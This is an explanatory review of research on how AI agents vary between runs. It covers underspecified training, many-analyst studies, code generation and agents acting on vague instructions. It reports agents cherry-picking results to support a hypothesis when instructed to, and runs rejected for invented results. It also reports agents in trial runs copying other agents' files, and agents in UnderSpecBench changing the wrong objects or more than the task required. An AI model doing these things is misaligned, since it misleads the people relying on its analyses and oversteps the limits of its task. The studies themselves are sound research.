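| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Final text only | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

For a question about administrative and usage reports in one product, one run began with four searches and another with three, on partly different topics. The question doesn't determine how many searches to start with. The agent also has no signal that it has found enough, and in 89.8% of the runs that retrieved the right page, it kept searching afterwards.

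The table shows the first visible difference between runs, which need not be what made their answers differ. Gupta and colleagues looked for differences only in pairs of runs whose answers were not equivalent. If runs with equivalent answers also often began with different numbers of searches, that number may matter little. The shares also depend on the method, which counted any difference in the number of searches but counted differences in wording only past a fixed threshold. The researchers did not try other thresholds.

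Runs that searched the same way still sometimes contradicted each other. This happened in 185 of the pairs that differed only in the final text. For example, when asked what a development sandbox is, one run wrote that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and another wrote that they can be, with caution.

A simpler system that searched once before answering found the right page 61.8% of the time, so the freedom to plan searches did not improve that rate. A language model graded the agent's answers as much more complete than the simpler system's, but the retrieved documents supported fewer of the agent's claims.

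### Underspecified training

"Underspecified" has an older meaning in machine learning, which refers to how a model is trained, not to the instruction it later receives. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to a training pipeline, meaning the model design, data and procedure that together produce a trained model. A pipeline is underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, then determine which model it produces. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

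One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is how long they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\Big(\beta-\frac1D\Big)I,$$

so early case numbers reveal only the difference $\beta-1/D$. A rate of 0.5 per day with an infectious period of 4 days gives growth of 0.25 per day. So does a rate of 0.3 with a period of 20 days. Both fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first pair of values has about 15% of the population infected at once and the second about 53%. A program that fits the early data may return either, depending on its starting values.

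The same thing happens with large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All scored very close to 75.9% on the standard test, but that score did not determine how well each would handle images unlike those in training. They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, most of it from British people. A predictor's performance on British test data was only weakly correlated with its performance on people from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

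In these cases the variation lies between trained models. Each classifier gives the same picture the same label every time. Run-to-run inconsistency is variation within one trained model, whose parameters stay fixed while its output changes. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $r$ for some number that describes the result, such as the gigabytes freed, the total variance splits into two parts:

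$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{between runs of one model}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{between trained models}}.$$

Rerunning an agent shows only how its own runs vary. Measuring how trained models vary would require repeating the training. One test is enough to show how an image classifier labels a given image, but an agent that keeps an archive in one run may delete it in the next.

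In both cases, several options satisfy the criterion equally well, so something irrelevant to it decides between them. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish between the 50 classifiers, and the instruction "remove old backups" doesn't specify whether "old" means one week or two.

Training might also cause run-to-run inconsistency. If it rewards every acceptable result equally, it doesn't push the model toward any one of them, so the model may keep varying among them. Recent work supports only the claim that equal rewards don't favor a particular result. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied training that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is the total probability of the correct answers, so a model that always gives the same correct answer and a model that spreads its choices evenly over all of them both get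 the maximum.

But training doesn't necessarily leave the odds where they were. The model learns from answers that it samples itself, so a correct answer that comes up more often gets reinforced more often. In a toy experiment, Lochab and colleagues started with equal odds for every answer, and chance imbalances grew until one correct answer had taken over. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar drift without any sampling noise. Applied to two correct answers with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, their equation becomes

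$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(1-Z)(p_i-p_j),$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of a correct answer. The more likely answer pulls further ahead as long as the model still makes mistakes.

Many training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best possible policy is

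$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(y\mid x)/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\big).$$

At this optimum, two answers with the same reward $R$ keep their original odds, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40. Real training may stop well short of it, and Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty only opposes the drift and needs careful tuning. Equal rewards can therefore preserve an agent's variation or leave only an option that nobody deliberately chose. Other habits may come with that option, since Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that training can strengthen or weaken traits that the reward doesn't target.

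Some evidence suggests that the narrowing matters outside toy problems. Lochab and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, adding a penalty that evens out the odds among correct answers. On one competition test, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeded rose by up to 10 percentage points. The models were small, and a program could check the answers to the problems. The effect of equal rewards on agents remains a conjecture for open tasks, where no program can list the acceptable results.

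## What happens when many agents analyse the same data?

Researchers have studied data analysis more closely than any other open-ended task. Every agent gets the same data and question and answers with a number, so differences between runs are easy to measure. Researchers also know how much people disagree on such tasks.

### Disagreement among human analysts

In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams used one football dataset to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues,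 2026).

Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 finance teams the same 720 million trades and six hypotheses about how a market had changed. The teams' estimates varied because they chose different analyses, and Menkveld and colleagues called this variation "nonstandard errors". It was about as large as the standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would probably change with a different sample of data.

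Such disagreement extends beyond a few well-known datasets. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each study, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance.

None of this measures how consistent a single analyst is, because the teams differed in training, habits and opinions. Repeated runs of an agent can measure it, since each run can start with no memory of the others, whereas a person analysing the same data again would remember the first attempt.

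### Nearly 5,000 audited analyses

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected 4,946 complete analyses from agents. The analyses covered three datasets: the football data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers ran the agents on two Claude and two Qwen models and set the temperature to 1.0 so that chance would add to the variety.

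Each task specified the quantity to estimate, such as the difference between dark- and light-skinned players in the probability of receiving a red card. The agents still had to decide how to clean the data, which other variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

An AI auditor then read the full record of every run, including the code and its output, and rejected runs that contained invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty. It passed 67% of the runs. Estimates from the runs that passed still varied widely, and on the survey data they ranged from negative to positive. A pass means only that the auditor found the analysis acceptable. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to evaluate such auditors.

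Each agent also had one of five personas, an attitude described in its instructions. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The other two told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these made the search its main goal. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher with this strongest persona than with the doubting one, by 34 percentage points on the survey data and 66 points on the programming trial.

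Most of this shift came from the instruction to search. The doubting and believing personas differed only modestly. The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with the two searching personas, compared with 21% to 23% for the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The shift measures the effect of different instructions, and the range of estimates pools four models and five personas, so neither measures run-to-run inconsistency. But the experiment also includes many runs with the same model, persona and data. Two runs from such a group disagree about 50% of the time when half the group's runs support the hypothesis, and 18% of the time when one in ten does. Bertran and colleagues plot the share of supporting runs for each group, but they don't calculate how much of the total spread lies within groups.

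They also tried a much more detailed instruction, giving agents the written specification of one human team from the football study and letting them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's own, and the decisions the specification left open did not change the conclusion. We would expect this if much of the spread comes from choices the instruction leaves to the agent. But the test covered only one specification for one famous dataset, and in pilot runs some agents had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

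### Dollars or shares

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave agents more freedom by letting them choose what to measure. The study used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trading records (66 GB, about 7 billion rows) for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market, and estimated the yearly trend in six properties of the market. A typical agent took 53 minutes and cost about $3.

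The table shows the spread of their answers. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates. The last column gives the share of the variance that the most important fork explains by itself, and the other figures are in percent per year.

| Trend in | Median | Interquartile range | Range among agents that made the same choice at the main fork | Main fork | Variance explained |
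|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 | Keeping or dropping signs, closely followed by the measure of efficiency (16%) | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
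| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out one measure that six agents used | Measure of impact | 62% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. The instruction did not say whether to measure it by the number of shares traded (share volume) or by the money exchanged (dollar volume). Agents that used dollar volume typically found that trading grew by 6.1% a year, and agents that used share volume found that it shrank by 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because if the price of a share rises by about 11% a year, investors can trade 4.6% fewer shares and still exchange about 6% more money.

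Sixty of the 150 agents used share volume. If the other 90 all used dollar volume, the middle half of the estimates stretches from one group to the other, a width of about $6.1-(-4.6)=10.7$ points, which is almost exactly the figure in the table. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half is at most 0.25 points wide. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one agent's result would have had no warning that another run might report the opposite trend.

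The interquartile range can also miss a split like this. If only one agent in ten had used share volume, the middle half of the estimates would all have come from agents that used dollar volume, and the range would have been far smaller. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, all but one used share volume, and the range fell to 1.7 points. The remaining agent used dollar volume and found growth of 5.8% a year.

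Volume is also the extreme case. For market efficiency, realised spread and volatility, the main fork explains only 14% to 21% of the variance, so other choices must matter too. The main fork for market efficiency arose among agents that measured it by autocorrelation, which is how well one price movement predicts the next. Agents that kept the sign of the autocorrelation found a typical trend of −0.6% a year, and those that dropped it found +1.6%.

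### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tested whether criticism would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Two AI reviewers rated each report and wrote comments, and the agents revised their work. 42% of the agents switched to a different measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

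Next, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. This time, the interquartile range of the estimates fell by 80% to 99% within some groups of agents that used the same kind of measure. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top reports.

Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, and the results for volume support them. After reading the top reports, 87% of the agents using dollar volume switched to share volume, while 68% of those using share volume switched to dollar volume. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most switches should have been toward that measure. With 90 agents starting on dollar volume and 60 on share volume, these switches would leave about 53 on dollar volume and 97 on share volume, so the group would still report opposite trends. In earlier trial runs, some agents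 had found and copied other agents' files, so Gao and Xiao ran each agent in an isolated container.

In the experiment, agreement among agents that had seen each other's work was weak evidence that their answer was right. The experiment used only one round of review with simple instructions, and a better procedure might work.

### One model, one instruction

The 150 Claude agents had the same instructions but ran on two models, and Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the spread comes from differences between the models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. There is a 49% chance that two agents picked at random from all 150 would disagree about whether to use autocorrelation. The chance is 23% for two Sonnet agents and zero for two Opus agents.

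Gao and Xiao don't give the interquartile range for each model, or say how each model's agents split between dollar volume and share volume. But 60 agents chose share volume, which matches neither the 100 Sonnet agents nor the 50 Opus agents, so at least one model must have chosen dollars in some runs and shares in others.

*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) reports the cleanest test of run-to-run inconsistency. The researchers gave a fixed version of GPT-5.2 the same prompt 158 times, asking it to test the six hypotheses that the 164 finance teams had tested. In each run, the model received a description of the data and wrote code, which the researchers' software ran. If the code failed or left out a result, the model revised it. Differences between these runs can't come from a change of model, persona or prompt wording.

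| Trend in | Middle half, GPT-5.2 | Middle half, human teams | Middle 80%, GPT-5.2 | Middle 80%, human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realised spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realised spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Share of client trades made by market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
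| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

The figures are widths in percentage points per year. On five of the six questions, the middle half of the runs spanned at least 4 points. One model given one instruction can therefore vary about as much as a group of human experts, although it produced fewer extreme results on most questions.

The question about market orders is an odd exception. It should be one of the easiest, because the data identify client trades and market orders, yet one run in ten reported growth of 120% a year or more. Huang, Menkveld and Yu also matched each run to the closest path through a list of forks from the human study and looked up the estimate that path gives. The middle 80% of these estimates spanned only 0.5 points. The runs had evidently made nearly the same choices at the listed forks, so most of the spread in their reported growth probably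 came from unlisted choices or coding mistakes.

An agent's conclusion, like its estimate, can vary between runs. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two agents 20 times each on the immigration question from the 73-team study. Claude Code, on Opus 4.7, concluded in two runs that immigration reduces support for social policy, and in 18 that the evidence did not support this. For Codex, on GPT-5.5, the counts were three and 17. Two randomly chosen runs of the same agent would therefore reach different conclusions 19% of the time for Claude Code and 27% for Codex.

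They then told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this instruction, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs. Two runs picked at random would still disagree 19% of the time, so the instruction reversed the agent's usual conclusion without making it less consistent. Codex barely changed, going from three supporting runs to five.

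Claude Code's estimates also hardly changed, but the way it drew a conclusion from them did. Under the original instruction, half of its reports quoted a rule, fixed in advance, for when to call the hypothesis supported, compared with only two out of 20 under the new instruction.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this variation. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature. The models estimated how the reappointment rate changes with the number of appointments. The estimated slope varied in size and sign, and some runs at temperature 0 led to different conclusions.

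The estimates formed clusters because of mundane differences between runs, such as how they ordered records with the same date or whether they kept records with no department name. Most runs still found no significant relationship, so the conclusions varied less than the slopes. The models wrote their scripts without seeing any output, so the experiment shows how much the code can vary, but not whether an agent that could inspect its results would notice and correct the differences.

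### How a belief can steer an analysis

Variation between personas can look like run-to-run inconsistency to someone who sees only the final reports. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) kept the AI model, data and question the same and changed only the persona, a short statement of belief. On the immigration question, 20 agents received a pro-immigration persona and 20 an anti-immigration one. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. The average gap between the two groups' reported estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

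The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round but diverged in later rounds. One anti-immigration agent found a negative relationship and took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent found essentially the same relationship, attributed it to differences between countries, and added controls for them. Both responses are defensible. The groups' results still differed, though by less, even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to people's attitudes.

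They also pooled the estimates from 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review, including some by neutral agents. The central 95% of these estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. That range combines the effects of persona and chance, so it shows how widely the answers the data can support vary, not how much one agent's answers vary between identical runs.

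Alizadeh and colleagues also tried an anti-immigration persona and found no detectable shift in the average estimate or the conclusions. They used newer models and averaged over everything each agent had estimated, whereas Miao and colleagues compared the single result that each agent chose to report. The agents' choice of result widened the gap between personas, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. It can't explain all of it, because Miao's agents already differed by persona before they chose. Belief alone evidently influences some agents in some settings, but explicitly requesting supportive results has had much larger effects.

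### Fewer forks than people

Agents often use a narrower range of methods than human analysts. Huang, Menkveld and Yu found that GPT-5.2 mostly estimated trends by fitting a straight line to the plain values, while the human teams were split more evenly between this and other methods. Some teams also removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading, which the model rarely did.

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents fitted a trend line too. None calculated the average relative change from one period to the next, which 58% of the human finance teams had done. The task's wording may have contributed, since the agents had to report an average change per year, which suggests a trend line. Still, a small spread between runs can mean only that the agents share a habit.

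The pattern isn't universal. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. The study measured the overlap between two models as the number of choices they shared divided by the number of distinct choices made in either. The typical overlap was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams, so Claude Code's methods were roughly as varied as the human teams' methods.

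Both agents were still narrower than the human teams in their choice of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's did. Counting methods can therefore overstate how thoroughly an agent has explored a question, because the agent may try dozens of statistical models and still almost never vary the choice that would change the answer.

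### Testing every fork

Repeating a whole analysis is an inefficient way to find such choices, because most runs turn up the same ones and a rare but important one may never appear. Gao and Xiao therefore developed agentic multiverse analysis, in which agents list the choices and systematically test combinations of them. They applied it to ten published papers.

An agent first reproduces the paper's main result from the paper's data. A second agent lists every decision in the analysis and the options for each, producing 138 to 266 options per paper. A third agent, which did not help write the list, judges whether each option suits the question, is statistically sound and differs from the others. Before anyone has seen a result, it also decides how to test for statistical significance. A fourth agent writes a program that runs a grid of the most important valid combinations, and a fifth checks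 the program. Serious errors must be fixed before the results count.

The method cost a median of $56 per paper and produced 1,755 estimates. For each paper, Gao and Xiao report how many estimates have the same sign as the published result, and how many are also statistically significant. In one paper, all 216 estimates had the published sign, but a typical one was half as large as the published effect. In another, 78% of the 108 informative estimates had the opposite sign. That paper's published result came entirely from comparing places that adopted a policy with places that already had it.

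A result can be unsound even when many estimates support it. In a third paper, 91 of 192 estimates were significant and in the same direction as the published result, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the event that supposedly caused it.

The program tries the combinations in a fixed grid, so its results don't depend on which option an agent prefers in a given run. Chance can still affect how the agents list and judge the forks. Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with an OpenAI model, which gave the same verdict as the Claude agents on 66% of the options that both had listed and reached the same overall conclusion on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, the OpenAI model never proposed a control for existing trends that the Claude agents had included in every estimate. The published result survived in 46% of the estimates with the OpenAI model, compared with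 10% with the Claude agents. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. Their comparison doesn't show whether the same model would produce the same list twice.

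## Does a vague instruction always make an agent inconsistent?

A vague instruction can still lead to the same result in every run if the agent nearly always picks the same reading of it. When an agent picks reading $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance that $k$ runs all pick the same reading is $\sum_i p_i^{\,k}$. With two readings, ten runs all agree less than 1% of the time at a 60/40 split, 60% of the time at 95/5, and about 90% of the time at 99/1. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents split 60/40 between dollars and shares, so their reports conflicted, but many vague instructions don't produce such a split.

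### Ten programs that behave alike

Software researchers often assume that a model given a vague request will write programs that do different things, so disagreement between the programs can warn that the request is vague. Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption on three benchmarks: MBPP (378 short Python problems), HumanEval (164 more) and LiveCodeBench (182 contest problems). They used the original descriptions and versions that earlier work had deliberately made vague. MBPP had three vague versions: ambiguous descriptions that fit several programs, incomplete ones that omit a requirement, and contradictory ones that have conflicting requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote up to 25 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8.

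Richter and Papadakis grouped the programs by behaviour. Programs $P$ and $P'$ belong to the same group if $P(x)=P'(x)$ for every test input $x$, however different their code looks. If all the programs for a problem fall into one group, the problem counts as a semantic collapse.

Vagueness did increase disagreement on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two random programs for a problem give different outputs on a random test input rose by a factor of 2.79. But on the vague versions of MBPP, all ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the problems, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness. Even with 25 programs per problem, all of them behaved identically for 24% to 62% of the problems.

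In one of the problems, the request is for the maximum of a mixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number, whole or not, but the developer's tests show that the intended result was the largest whole number. Someone comparing Claude's programs would have seen no sign that the request had another reading.

Collapse is benign if the single reading is the one the person intended, and harmful ("detrimental" in Richter and Papadakis) if it isn't. The table shows how often each occurred with GPT-4.1-mini. The last column follows from the other two.

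| Vague problems | All ten programs alike | All ten alike and wrong | Share wrong when all ten agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

Repeating a request can't distinguish benign from harmful collapse, because the difference depends on what the user wanted. Suppose two users type the same request, but one wants the largest number in a list and the other wants the largest whole number. The model gives both the same ten programs. The collapse is benign for the first user and harmful for the second, and neither can tell which from the programs' agreement. A tool that asks a clarifying question only when the programs disagree wouldn't ask either user one.

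Running the model more often reveals only whether it has other readings at all. If $k$ programs all agree, one can be 95% confident that any other behaviour has a probability below $\epsilon$, where

$$k=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

Even when ten programs agree, the model could therefore still follow another reading in up to 26% of attempts. Getting that figure below 1% takes about 300 programs per problem, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP, and all 300 could still be identical and wrong. Raising the temperature helps only a little. On the original MBPP descriptions, harmful collapse with GPT-4.1-mini fell from 15.1% of problems at a temperature of 0.2 to 10.3% at 1.0.

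Some of the harmful collapse has little to do with vagueness. On LiveCodeBench, it was about as common with the original descriptions as with the vague ones, so the models were probably repeating the same mistakes on hard problems. The contradictory descriptions guarantee a high failure rate because no program can meet conflicting requirements and only one resolution counts as correct. Programs that differ only on untested inputs also count as alike, which makes collapse look more common than it is.

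The models also wrote each function in a single reply, whereas an agent can look for more information first. What it finds might rule out the wrong reading of the instruction in every run, or only in some.

### Guessing what the prompt leaves out

Strong defaults are useful when they match what people want, and they often do. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One travel requirement was to warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the rest. Scripts and AI graders then checked the answers against all 20.

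In 41.1% of cases, the model tested (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o or o3-mini) met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, so people more often need to state the conditional ones.

These guesses were sensitive to changes in the prompt and the model. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was left unstated as when it was stated. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the figure for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to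 write it.

The study compares prompts and model versions, not repeated runs. An agent could guess the same way in every run for months and then guess differently after an update, even though the instruction had not changed. Someone who tested the agent only before the update would not have known to expect the change.

But the models met a smaller share of requirements when the prompt stated many at once. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other formatting rules. Others were met less often without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a limited ability to follow many instructions at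 once.

A search program then chose which requirements to state to Llama. It left out many that the model already met by default. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter, and the model met 3.8% more of the full set of requirements. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, so the size of the loss may be different for current agents.

### Acting on a guess

A wrong guess in a piece of text is usually easy to correct, but an agent may delete something. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench from 69 types of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They based each one on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The instructions vary along three axes:

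- how clearly they state the intended action (four levels);
- how precisely they identify the object to act on (four levels);
- how far the consequences would reach if something went wrong (two levels).

The combinations give 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Ji and colleagues tested five agents built from three harnesses and three models. The agents could act without human approval. A program compared the system's state before and after each run and recorded a boundary violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or more than the task required.

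| Agent | Runs in which it acted | Violations, all runs | Violations, runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

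The study's abstract gives the violation rate as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but the detailed results show that this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the violation rate is 27.0% to 46.3%. In the runs where the agents did not act, they asked a question, refused, or stopped without making a relevant change.

Vagueness about which object to change was the most damaging kind. Of the runs in which agents acted, 9.6% changed the wrong object when the instruction named it precisely, and 75.1% did when the description was vaguest. The possible harm had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the consequences were contained and in 64.0% when the instruction placed the operation on a shared or live system.

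Ji and colleagues don't report running any prompt more than once with the same agent, so their results don't show whether the guesses vary from run to run. Judging from the records, agents seem to infer a plausible object from what they find in the system. Every run of a task starts from the same system, so an agent could well make the same inference each time.

### Stable defaults on open tasks

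In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code open requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication" or "i need a database, what should i use". The requests covered 20 categories of software, with five phrasings each, in up to four new projects. The researchers ran every prompt three times on each of three Claude models and restored the project to its original state after each prompt. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained an identifiable main choice.

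With the same model, prompt and project, all three runs agreed in 73% of cases, only two agreed in 25%, and all three differed in 2.5%. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | All three runs agree | Two agree | All differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Payments | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Databases | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| User authentication | 60% | 33% | 7% |
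| Background jobs | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| Real-time updates | 40% | 47% | 13% |

The agent chose GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 94% of the time, although several other products would have worked. The instruction didn't specify a product, but the agent's default kept its choices mostly the same.

Even for real-time updates, the category with the least agreement, runs agreed far more often than the overall mix of choices would suggest. The most common choice made up only 21% of the total. If each run had drawn independently from that mix, three runs would have agreed at most about 4% of the time, since $\sum_i p_i^3$ can't exceed the square of the largest share. They actually agreed 40% of the time. Much of the variety therefore came from differences between models, projects and phrasings rather than from chance.

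The defaults could also change abruptly from one model to the next. In the project built with the web framework Next.js, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma as the tool for working with the database 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a newer competitor, every time. Ong and Vikati suspect that more recent training data explains the shift.

Several of these choices would usually satisfy the person asking, so the agreement does them little harm. It matters more to companies whose products the agent rarely picks. The study is limited evidence of consistency, because three runs can easily miss a rare choice and agreement on a product doesn't mean the agent installed it the same way. The existing project also made some choices nearly inevitable, and Claude itself extracted the choices from the responses.

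### How training narrows a model's answers

Strong defaults come partly from the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that equally good answers earn different rewards in this training because the people who rate them prefer familiar text, a preference the paper calls typicality bias. If the rewards were equal, the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the base model would keep the answers' original odds.

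In their model, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base model gives it, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise. The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. In the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$, the bias term becomes an extra power of $\pi_0$:

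$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}}.$$

Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0^{\gamma}$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability for each answer. A 60/40 split in the base model becomes 88/12 if $\gamma$ is 5 and 98/2 if it is 10. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is part of the trained model.

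To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence of the bias in that dataset, but it doesn't give $\gamma$ for any particular assistant, because $\gamma$ also depends on how the assistant's developers trained it.

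If training sharpens a model's reading of instructions in the same way, the model will settle on the most typical reading. That would usually help, since most people who make a common request mean the usual thing by it. Any harm would fall mainly on people with unusual needs, such as an administrator who keeps the only copy of an archive among routine backups.

A model can repeat one answer in every run even when it can list the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200. But when they asked it to describe that distribution in a single reply, it gave the correct 70/30 split.

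Raising the temperature couldn't fix this. On some tests, the model gave its most likely answer such a high probability that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

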